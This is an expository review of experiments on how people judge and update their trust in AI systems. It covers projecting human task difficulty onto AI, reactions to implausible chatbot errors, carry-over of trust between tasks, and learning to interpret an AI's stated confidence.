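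A manager who starts out pessimistic and never uses the AI sees no results that could contradict the pessimism. Full use and no use can therefore both last, but splitting the work between people and the AI can't, even when it is best. Economists call such a lasting state a Berk-Nash equilibrium, meaning that the choice is best given the person's belief, and the belief fits the resulting evidence as well as the person's model allows. Dreyfuss and Raux also consider an AI that improves over time. A manager who projects human difficulty onto the AI starts using it too late, and then uses it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

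*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that people in earlier research showed a similar tendency to decide that a language model either could or could not do something. The manager's version is harder to maintain, because anyone who tallied results for easy and hard problems separately would soon notice that people did better on the easy ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux had participants make 60 choices, 30 for each kind of problem. Each time, participants picked either a person or the AI to solve a problem, then learned whether their pick had solved it. Afterwards, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Half the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo whose replies appeared as if typed. The rest dealt with a "black box" with no human features, which Dreyfuss and Raux expected to weaken projection.

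| Final choice | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |

How the AI was presented mattered, but the theorem describes only a minority of these participants. Even with the human-like AI, more than half reached the policy that a person who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI could never settle on. It was also tempting to stop at using the AI for everything, which would solve 13.2 of the final 20 problems on average, only 1.2 fewer than the best policy.

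Participants' stated beliefs raise a further doubt about the explanation. After their 60 choices, those with the human-like AI thought on average that it solved 71% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, which is close to its true flat pattern. They also thought people solved 72% of the easy problems. Someone who thinks the AI and people are equally good at easy problems can choose the AI for them without projecting. Participants with the black box estimated on average that the AI solved 61% of easy problems and people solved 69%, so their choice was clearer. The difference in over-use remained about 20 percentage points after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for what participants had believed before the 60 choices. But the averages could hide a group who did project fully, and the experiment doesn't show how large any such group was.

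People in an earlier sample of 309 were also less likely to use the black box for everything, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Many of them had misjudged which kind of problem was harder for people. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the sample in the table.

### Mistakes that look unreasonable

People also expect an AI to share their sense of which questions are alike. ParentData.org offers a chatbot, Dewey, that matches each question to a stock of answers checked by the site's staff. When the match is wrong, a parent gets good advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Neither helps, but a person might make the first mistake and would be very unlikely to make the second.

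Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real exchanges in which parents had asked Dewey the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. In each pair, other parents had rated one mistake much more reasonable than the other. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

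Parents' belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of the parents who saw unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it, so the evidence about lasting use is much weaker than the evidence about trust.

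The parents' reaction was not necessarily foolish, since a strange mistake may mean the system has other strange faults. But people who react this way may punish most heavily the errors that are easiest to catch. A parent who asks about car seats will easily see that advice about baby food doesn't answer the question, but could mistake advice about installing the seat for an answer.

In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could use the finding to train systems to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, rather than only to give more good answers. This would help users who would otherwise abandon a good system after one strange reply. But if the number of errors stayed the same, it would also replace obvious errors with plausible ones.

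### From one question to another

School mathematics is one field, but a chatbot user may ask about several, such as law and cooking. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across fields. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

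For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, should make no difference to what they expect in arithmetic. To find pairs that did matter, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to help choose later pairs. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

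Wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right ones. Across random pairs of questions, the trained model estimated a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts this asymmetry, although Vafa and colleagues caution that such examples do not always hold.

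The finding that most answers don't change people's expectations seems to conflict with Kelly and colleagues' study, in which participants' expectations of an AI system on four trivia topics changed almost together. The difference may be due to the amount of evidence, since Kelly's participants saw scores on dozens of questions and Vafa's saw one answer. People may not bother to report a change of half a percentage point.

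Vafa and colleagues also argue that a better model can give its users worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user may correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but assume the second can do all mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, they will give the first model only the arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. They will give the second model all 300 questions and get 100 wrong answers, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

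To look for this effect in real models, they scored eight of them on how well people's expectations would match their answers. For each question, the score is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the expected chance that it is right, and *α* sets how much errors matter. A higher *α* represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). They divided the total by its maximum, so that a perfect match scores 1. For a user who needs 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For one who needs 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

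This reversal supports only a narrow claim, that people would be about equally overconfident on the questions each model gets wrong. At the 99% setting, almost all the weight falls on those questions, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would give it about a 62% chance of answering them correctly. The figure for Alpaca is 61%. GPT-4 gets far fewer questions wrong, so a user who relied on it would probably still encounter fewer errors. The expectations were also BERT's estimates of what people would believe after one answer, not the beliefs of people who had used the models.

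### When easy mistakes made little difference

The most direct challenge to the importance of projection is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

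More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid about the same whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) or hard ones (25 cents), with an adjusted difference of about 1 cent (standard error 1 cent, p = 0.16). The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 cents, but it can't rule out a smaller one, such as the 2 or 3 cents by which two additional errors lowered the average bid.

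One possible explanation is that even the "hard" diagrams were not very hard for people. The simplest had three boxes and the most complex had seven, and most people could draw either. Even somebody who fully projects human difficulty onto AI would then have little reason to treat errors on easy and hard diagrams differently. TIMSS problems varied more in difficulty, from ones that nearly everybody solved to ones that most people failed.

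Anthis and colleagues also gave participants more evidence, showing them ten results and a summary, whereas participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's test of belief revision saw a single answer. A person who knows that the tool succeeded seven times out of ten may use that figure without asking which three it failed. Averaging the bids could also hide learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out.

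Beliefs did shift a little. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy diagrams lowered these ratings more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036, one-sided). Perhaps mistakes on easy tasks lower people's opinion of a tool without changing what they will pay for it. But the parents who saw unreasonable mistakes did change their choices, so this can't be a general rule.

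Familiarity with AI may matter too. Anthis and colleagues found that people who said they rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while people who followed the subject more closely did not. By 2026 many users had heard that AI can fail at simple things, so an easy error surprises them less. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs a separate test.

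They explain this by separating two properties of an error pattern. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people readily use one because its limits are obvious. In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams were as easy to notice as errors on complex ones. The two patterns affected users' bids about equally, as we would expect if users care mainly about clarity.

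The distinction also fits Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-choice experiment. Blue and green borders marked the two kinds of problem, so participants could easily see where the AI did better than people, and over half chose the best policy. It also fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that players earned less when an error pattern was more complex. Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested the distinction directly. A direct test would compare easy errors that follow an obvious feature with those that follow a hidden one.

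Projection therefore seems to matter most at the start, when a user has seen only a few answers and has no other way to guess what the system can do. Its influence should fade if the user sees many results, sorted so that the pattern is visible, but few users of a general-purpose assistant do.

### Human difficulty and the errors of 2026 models

ChatGPT 3.5 and the models that Vafa and colleagues tested are now several generations old. People may still assume that tasks hard for people are hard for AI, but the harm this does depends on how well human difficulty predicts the errors of current models.

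On some kinds of reasoning, what people find hard predicts AI errors fairly well. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave people and eight language models 160 short stories and asked which of two explanations fitted each one better. The share of people who chose correctly on each story correlated strongly with the share of models that did (*r* = 0.67, after adjusting for length). On stories that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people were right only 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Ambiguous stories may account for some of this agreement, since people and models would both "fail" a story whose official answer is doubtful. The study also used openly available models, such as DeepSeek-R1, rather than the leading models of 2026.

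*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that, for 42 open models, the more strongly a model favoured the correct answer to an everyday reasoning question, the more people got that question right. But this link depends on the kind of model. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which used deliberately confusing computer code, the accuracy of small reasoning models correlated moderately with human accuracy (0.30 to 0.47). The correlation was close to zero for models trained to code or follow instructions but not to reason.

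Stronger models can do well even on the problems people find hardest. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared models with people on Dutch word puzzles and found that models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had failed to solve. A user who expected the model to struggle where people do would not have given it those puzzles, or would have distrusted its answers.

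AI systems can also fail at tasks people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set visual tasks such as counting faces or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6% right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Newer models may do better, and the five best in Google researchers' *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) correctly answered at least 96% of the questions that are easy for people on a single try. Still, someone who judged Claude Fable 5 by its strong coding results would have greatly overestimated its ability to count loops.

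Even on written exams, the link between what people find hard and what AI finds hard can be weak. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty for language models with several human-based measures of difficulty. The correlations were positive but weak on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder set covering many subjects. Some of the measures, such as question length, are cruder than the share of people who get a question wrong, which may partly explain the poor match.

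How hard people find a task therefore predicts the performance of some 2026 models better than it predicted ChatGPT 3.5's performance on school mathematics, at least for everyday reasoning in words. It is a poor guide to how well the strongest models can handle hard problems, and it failed badly on visual tasks. A user who relies on it will tend to underuse such models for difficult written work and trust them too much with images.

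Leading models differ from one another in which tasks they get wrong, so replacing the human scale of difficulty with a single "AI scale" would not solve the problem. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on about 100 programming tasks written by experts. The scores of the two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 percentage points, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. A programmer who has learned which tasks one of them gets wrong can't assume the other will fail on the same ones.

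## One assistant used for several kinds of task

A programmer who switches coding models knows that the system has changed. Someone who asks one chatbot to correct a paragraph, plan a weekend and identify a plant in a photograph gets no such signal between tasks, although the chatbot may be much better at one of them than another. Its performance on the first task may affect what they expect of it on the second.

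Biswas and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to measure this. Their 240 American participants worked with a single simulated assistant on three tasks of ten trials each, for a total of 7,200 trials. The assistant was right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% in questions about pictures. Each participant did the tasks in a random order.

Before each task, participants rated their confidence in their own ability and the chance that the AI's first answer would be right. They also answered the two hypothetical questions used to measure the weight of a person's prior, one about a correct next answer and one about an incorrect one. In each trial, participants chose to use the AI's answer or give their own, saw the correct answer, and then rated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

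### How much carried over

Biswas and colleagues concluded that people don't start afresh with each task. Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than others started the next task an estimated 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one.

Part of this link may come from lasting differences between people. An optimist will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if nothing carries over. Such differences were large in this sample. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation had starting beliefs about 8 points higher on average. When Biswas and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, the link of 3 to 4 points shrank to 0.4, with a standard error of 0.5.

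That comparison probably understates the carry-over, because it rests on two transitions per person and both involve the second task. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it with a high belief too, and then start the third task nearer their usual level. Their starting belief therefore falls from the second task to the third, when carry-over should raise it.

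The random order of the tasks offers better evidence, because optimists and sceptics were equally likely to have just seen the AI do well. For each additional 10 points of accuracy in the previous task, participants' initial expectations for the next one were 0.9 points higher (standard error 0.2). Participants about to plan a trip therefore expected the AI's accuracy to be about 5 points higher if they had just seen it answer picture questions than if they had just seen it judge grammar. Expectations did carry over between tasks, but much less than the headline figure might suggest. Since the AI was always least accurate on grammar, the experiment can't show whether its low accuracy or something else about the grammar task lowered expectations.

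Participants also had little idea which tasks the AI would be good at. Among people who had finished the previous task with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, average starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, while its actual accuracy differed by up to 60 points.

### Half the Bayesian step

Within each task, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. *Conservative Updating* (2021) describes this kind of caution as a weighted average:

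new belief = *δ* × old belief + (1 − *δ*) × Bayesian belief

where *δ* is 0 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 1 for someone who never changes their mind. Biswas and colleagues estimated the slope of actual changes against Bayesian ones at 0.52, which corresponds to a *δ* of 0.48.

Suppose a participant starts at 70% with a prior weight of 9, and the AI's first answer is wrong. The Bayesian estimate is then (9 × 0.70 + 0)/10, or 63%, a drop of 7 points. A typical participant would move 52% of that distance, or 3.6 points, and report about 66%. The table continues the example to the end of the grammar task, in which the AI gets three out of ten answers right.

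| | After one wrong answer | After ten answers, three of them right |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian steps | 63% | 49% |
| 52% of each step | 66% | 59% |

After ten answers, even the ideal learner's estimate is 19 points above the true accuracy of 30%. Conservative updating adds another 10 points, but more of the error comes from the optimistic starting belief and the small number of answers.

The Bayesian step in this study takes the prior weight from participants' answers to the hypothetical questions, so a slope of 0.52 means roughly that they moved half as far as they had predicted. They may have learned too slowly, or they may have exaggerated how much one answer would sway them. Someone with a true weight of 19 would also move from 70% to about 66% after one wrong answer, and would be following Bayes' rule exactly. Many people also found the hypothetical questions difficult, and only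 343 of the 720 sets of replies passed the strictest consistency check. The slope of 0.52 comes from those 343 sets, although looser checks gave similar slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

People can also have good reasons to move less than the full step. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that people who think a signal may be uninformative should end up between their old belief and the ordinary Bayesian one. A participant might, for example, doubt the official answer to a disputed point of grammar. But stopping halfway would be justified only if the participant thought there was about a 50% chance that the feedback was uninformative, which is hard to believe for simple questions about pictures.

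### Acting on the belief

Participants who expected more of the AI used its answers more often. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of using the AI by about a fifth. With that belief held constant, 10 points more confidence in their own ability lowered the odds by about 14%. Research on older kinds of automation found the same link between belief and reliance, as Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) note in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*

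Biswas and colleagues conclude that reliance depends more on what people believe about the AI than on how accurate it is. The effect of belief is well supported, but the comparison with accuracy is weaker. The AI's accuracy never varied within a task, so their analysis can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task. At the same stated belief, the odds of using the AI were about three times as high for picture questions as for grammar. It would take a difference of about 65 points in belief to have the same effect.

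Participants may have preferred to judge grammar themselves because it felt easier. They may also have looked at the AI's answers and recognised good ones. The later reanalysis says they saw the AI's answer before they chose, whereas the original paper mentions the answer only as part of the feedback afterwards. If they saw it first, they could have relied on the AI more where it was more accurate without forming a correct belief about its accuracy.

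### Reports that did not move

In August 2026, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that participants did not change their stated belief after 67.3% of trials and changed it by less than five points after another 9%. The overall slope in this analysis was 0.494, but among the reports that did change it was 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08), close to a full Bayesian update.

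Most reports didn't change at all, and the rest changed about as much as they should have, so the overall slope of one half doesn't mean that participants shifted a little after every answer. With only a third of reports changing, a slope of about 0.3 might be expected. The actual slope was higher because reports changed more often when the evidence called for a bigger change. The odds of a change were almost four times as high after a result that completely contradicted the participant's belief as after one that completely matched it.

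People who adjust their beliefs in half steps will eventually get close to the truth if they see enough answers, but more of the same feedback may do nothing for people who don't respond to it. Some participants never changed their stated belief within any of the three tasks, so they were an average of 29.5 points off the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. The others went from 30.5 points off to 21.1. Both groups saw about equally surprising results, so those who never changed their belief had about as much reason to change it as the others.

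The figure of 0.949 comes only from reports that changed, so Biswas and colleagues don't conclude from it that people are good Bayesians once something gets their attention. Suppose a participant's real belief falls by 2 points after each of five answers, from 70% to 60%, when Bayes' rule calls for 4 points each time. If the participant rounds to the nearest ten, they report 70%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Over all five trials the report falls by 10 points instead of 20, which correctly shows that the participant is learning half as fast as Bayes' rule requires. But the one report that changed fell by 10 points instead of 4, so from that report alone the participant would seem to have overreacted.

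Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 possible rules for how a person's reports might change over the ten trials of a task. In their main comparison, which used 13 of these rules, "never change" fitted best in 233 of 656 cases, and a rule with different learning speeds for successes and failures fitted best in 171. Plain Bayesian updating fitted best in only six. The method favours simple rules, but that can't explain why "never change" did so much better than plain Bayesian updating, since neither has adjustable parameters. Ten trials are too few to tell which rule an individual follows. When the researchers simulated people who followed a known rule, the method identified "never change" correctly 60% of the time and some other rules only 4% of the time.

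### What people report and what they believe

A participant's belief may change even when their reported estimate doesn't, because they might round to a convenient number, ignore small changes or get tired of moving the slider. In *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024), 60 people watched a computer draw 2,000 coloured rings from a box and estimated the share of blue ones, which slowly changed. Some had to drag a slider to change their estimate, and on average they kept the same one for about 25 draws. For others the slider followed the mouse, and they kept an estimate for only 6 or 7 draws. Yet the first group's estimates were no less accurate overall. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people keep a private estimate and update the public one only when it seems worth the effort.

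Sometimes people do fail to take in the evidence. In *Belief adjustment* (Henckel, Menzies and colleagues, 2022), students guessed which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from and could earn up to £18 for an accurate guess. They changed their guess only about half the time, and when they did, they moved it about 80% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Students who could also do an unpaid counting task, offered as a distraction, changed their guesses less often. Rounding alone wouldn't produce that difference, so inattention was probably part of the cause.

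Others may have had no reason to change. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of people surveyed said that encountering made-up answers had left their trust in language models unchanged, while 31% reported a significant loss. Someone who already expects occasional made-up answers from a chatbot learns little from one more. On a scale from 0 to 100, a participant with a prior weight of 200 should move by less than half a point after one answer, which would hardly show. The hypothetical questions should have identified such people, but when someone says that neither result would change their mind, there is no gap from which to calculate a weight. Where replies gave no usable weight, the reanalysis usually used a default of 10, and it did so more often for participants who never moved.

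People's choices could help separate these explanations. If people start avoiding the AI after a run of errors but still report the same belief, their real belief has probably changed. The reanalysis didn't model beliefs and choices together, so the data so far show only how often people revise the belief they report, which may not match how often they change their minds.

### When a belief should carry over

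The original study treats any carry-over between tasks as a mistake because it assumes a rational participant would start each task afresh. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) calls this standard "choice independence", which means that people should judge an AI system on each task only by how it does on that task. This standard is correct only if success at one task gives no information about success at the other.

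Suppose a user is equally unsure about an assistant's accuracy on two tasks and thinks the two accuracies have a correlation of *r* across the assistants it might be. If the relation is roughly linear, Bayes' rule gives

expected accuracy on the second task = initial expectation + *r* × (change in expectation on the first)

If *r* is 0.35, a user who expected 70% on both kinds of task, and now expects 40% on the first, should lower their expectation for the second to about 60%. They should judge the second afresh only if *r* is zero. Even if the whole link of 3 to 4 points for every 10 were carry-over, that much carry-over would be reasonable for someone who believed the correlation was 0.3 to 0.4.

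A person who doesn't know how good their assistant is can sensibly assume that its abilities on different tasks are somewhat correlated, because newer models tend to beat older ones at many tasks. This assumption is less sensible for someone who knows the model well. They already know its general level, so a failure on one task is mostly evidence about that task. Kelly and colleagues found that people assume too strong a correlation between AI abilities. This leads them to carry over too much from one task to another, though some carry-over is usually justified.

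In this experiment, participants' initial beliefs about each new task would have been more accurate if they had ignored the assistant's earlier results. An assistant that scored 90% on the first task averaged 45% on the other two, and one that scored 30% averaged 75%, so good results on the first task predicted worse results later. Participants had no way of knowing this, so carrying over their beliefs was not a failure of reasoning.

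How much trust should carry over from one task to another also depends on how similar the tasks are. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people either a household robot or a simulated self-driving car succeeding or failing at two tasks. People's trust changed most for tasks of the same type, such as picking up a different object, and less, but still measurably, for another type, such as crossing a room. The researchers could predict these trust ratings with a Bayesian model in which a result affects beliefs about other tasks more when the tasks are more similar. The model doesn't show that people judged similarity correctly. A can and a bottle may look alike to a person but be quite different for a robot's gripper. Similarly, what is difficult for people can be a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI system.

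It is harder to judge whether users are wrong to generalise from one language to another. In *Mind the Gap!*, writers used an AI assistant to produce one charity advertisement in English and another in Spanish. Those who began with Spanish then used the English assistant less. Biswas and colleagues call this a faulty generalisation, because language models often write worse Spanish than English. But they also cite GPT-4's scores on a multilingual exam, which were 85.5% in English and 84% in Spanish. If an assistant is usually about equally good in both languages, poor Spanish is a reason to expect poor English. A writer who knew that this model had learned mostly from English text should have given the poor Spanish less weight. Whether or not the generalisation was faulty, it did no visible harm. When other people read the advertisements and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity,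 the order in which the writers had used the two languages made no difference to how much they gave.

Poor results on one task are a reasonable guide to how an AI will do on another only until the user has a good record for the second task. After that, the case for calling it an error to rely on the AI less is much stronger. *Mind the Gap!* describes an earlier experiment by Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) in which an AI made the best possible predictions in one task and a systematic error in an unrelated one. Participants saw its record on both, yet they relied on it less even in the task where its predictions couldn't be improved.

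Conservative updating makes an unhelpful carry-over last longer. Two users might start the grammar task with expectations 20 points apart because of what they saw earlier, both with a prior weight of 9. After the same ten answers, Bayes' rule would leave them about 9 points apart. If both take only 52% of each step, they will still be between 14 and 15 points apart. The user with higher expectations will accept more wrong answers while the difference lasts, and may move on to the next task before it disappears.

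People treat tasks differently when the consequences differ. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students who used one general-purpose agent, OpenClaw, trusted it least with drafting emails and most with recommendations. They also wanted to approve its actions far more often for emails. Students can ignore a recommendation, but they can't unsend an email. This is consistent with the evidence of carry-over, because a student may want to check every email before it goes out and still think that the agent writes good ones.

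## Learning to read an AI system's stated confidence

If an assistant attached an accurate confidence figure to every answer, its users wouldn't need to learn that it is weak at grammar and strong with pictures, because the figures would be low for grammar and high for pictures. Even inaccurate figures can help a user who learns what they mean. A user who notices that answers marked "90% sure" are right half the time can read 90% as 50%. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn to make such corrections from experience.

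### An AI whose confidence was the only clue

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. In each trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and found out immediately. Each right judgement earned one cent.

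The dots were a cover story, with the same number in each colour, so participants could not check the AI's answer by looking. The AI was right half the time, so always choosing "correct" or always choosing "wrong" would score about 50%. Participants could do better only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to whether it was right.

Each participant dealt with one of four versions of the AI. The table gives each version's median confidence and the share of trials that participants judged correctly.

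| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In every version, the AI's stated confidence levels for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, so a participant who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of trials correctly. With the overconfident AI, the best policy was to choose "correct" only when its stated confidence was 80% or more. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the early trials but only 19% in the late ones, while still accepting 92% of its right answers.

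Participants with the reversed AI started out worse than guessing because they took high confidence as a good sign. They then gained 27 percentage points, about as much as the other groups, which gained 24 to 32. But some participants improved much more than others. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. With the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% with each other version. If those non-learners were right half the time in the last ten trials, the learners must have been right about 84% of the time, nearly as often as people with the other versions.

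### Baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two changing quantities. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In the model,

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of stated confidence. The slope *w* is sensitivity to stated confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes stated confidence at face value, and someone with *w* = 0 ignores it.

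From participants' choices, Li and Steyvers estimated an average starting *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. At a stated confidence of 50%, the stated log-odds are zero, so the perceived log-odds are 0.60, which is an accuracy of 65%. At 90%, the stated log-odds are 2.20, so the perceived log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or 89%. At 10%, the perceived log-odds are −0.92, or 29%. People therefore began by taking high figures almost literally, but they thought low figures understated the AI's accuracy.

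After each trial, the participant learns whether the AI was right (1) or wrong (0). The prediction error *δ* is this outcome minus the perceived accuracy. The model then applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning:

new *b* = *b* + (learning rate for *b*) × *δ*

new *w* = *w* + (learning rate for *w*) × *δ* × log-odds of stated confidence

Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong. The participant expected 89% accuracy, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. For errors in this version, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for baseline trust (*b*) and 0.05 for the slope (*w*), so baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and the slope from 0.69 to 0.59. The participant now expects 82% accuracy instead of 89% when the AI states 90%, and 55% instead of 65% when it states 50%.

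By the last trial, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. The slope had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 for all three versions, including the standard one. For the overconfident AI, these values mean that participants thought an answer was as likely right as wrong when its stated confidence was about 66%. The true figure was about 73%, so they had corrected for most, but not all, of the overconfidence.

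The true slope was much steeper, at about 8. Even the standard AI was not calibrated in the strict sense, since when it stated 70% confidence, it was right more than 99% of the time. It is hard to tell how much participants underestimated this, because the model assumes that someone who sees a 70% chance that the AI is right will choose "correct" 70% of the time, so it can't distinguish real doubt from careless clicking.

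Li and Steyvers also found that baseline trust changed faster after errors (learning rate 0.46) than after right answers (0.29) when the AI was overconfident, and the reverse when it was underconfident. They conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. But participants didn't know which version of the AI they had, so they couldn't tell at first which outcomes would be informative. The estimated rates may partly reflect the beliefs people ended up with rather than how they learned them.

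### Ignoring a reversed signal without inverting it

With the reversed AI, learners finished with an average slope of −2.15 and non-learners with 0.01. Average baseline trust in this version was then 0.45. At that level, a learner would expect an answer marked 70% to be right only 20% of the time and one marked 30% to be right 91% of the time. A non-learner would expect 61% for both. Non-learners had come to ignore the confidence figures instead of inverting them, and so gave up a signal as informative as the standard AI's.

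Inattention explains at most about a third of the 44% who failed to learn, because fewer than 15% failed in each of the other versions, which presumably had similar numbers of inattentive people.

In the model, the rest comes from slow changes in the slope. After an error, the learning rate for the slope was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. The reversed AI typically stated a confidence of about 70% when it was wrong. The first such error would lower a learner's slope from 0.69 to 0.37, but a non-learner's only to 0.68. This comparison is partly circular, because Li and Steyvers grouped people by their accuracy late in the experiment, and those who scored well then must have changed how they read the confidence figures.

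The non-learners' slope still fell. At their estimated learning rates, 25 typical errors and 25 typical right answers would lower it from 0.69 to roughly zero, and further trials at the same rates would have made it negative. They may have been learning slowly rather than not at all, but 50 trials are too few to tell.

### Confidence in words

Chatbot users seldom see a confidence figure. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that users don't usually ask for one, and proposes that models express doubt with phrases such as "probably" or "I am not entirely sure".

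In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured what users can infer from a model's text. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, a probability they computed from the models' outputs and didn't show to participants.

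Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on this measure, but people's estimates scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the reader.

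People were also too confident in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, though the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of them right. A participant who had used chatbots for easier questions would expect them to get more right.

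In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step, which fits the positive starting slope that Li and Steyvers later found. It also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who learns to read confidence wording may still be misled by length.

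Strong wording is only a weak sign of accuracy in some models and no sign in others. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to include expressions of certainty or doubt in their answers to exam questions. Across five languages, GPT-4o got 15% of its strongly worded answers wrong, compared with 19% to 24% of all questions, depending on the language, so its strong wording was weak evidence that an answer was right. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever the wording, so a user would do best to ignore it.

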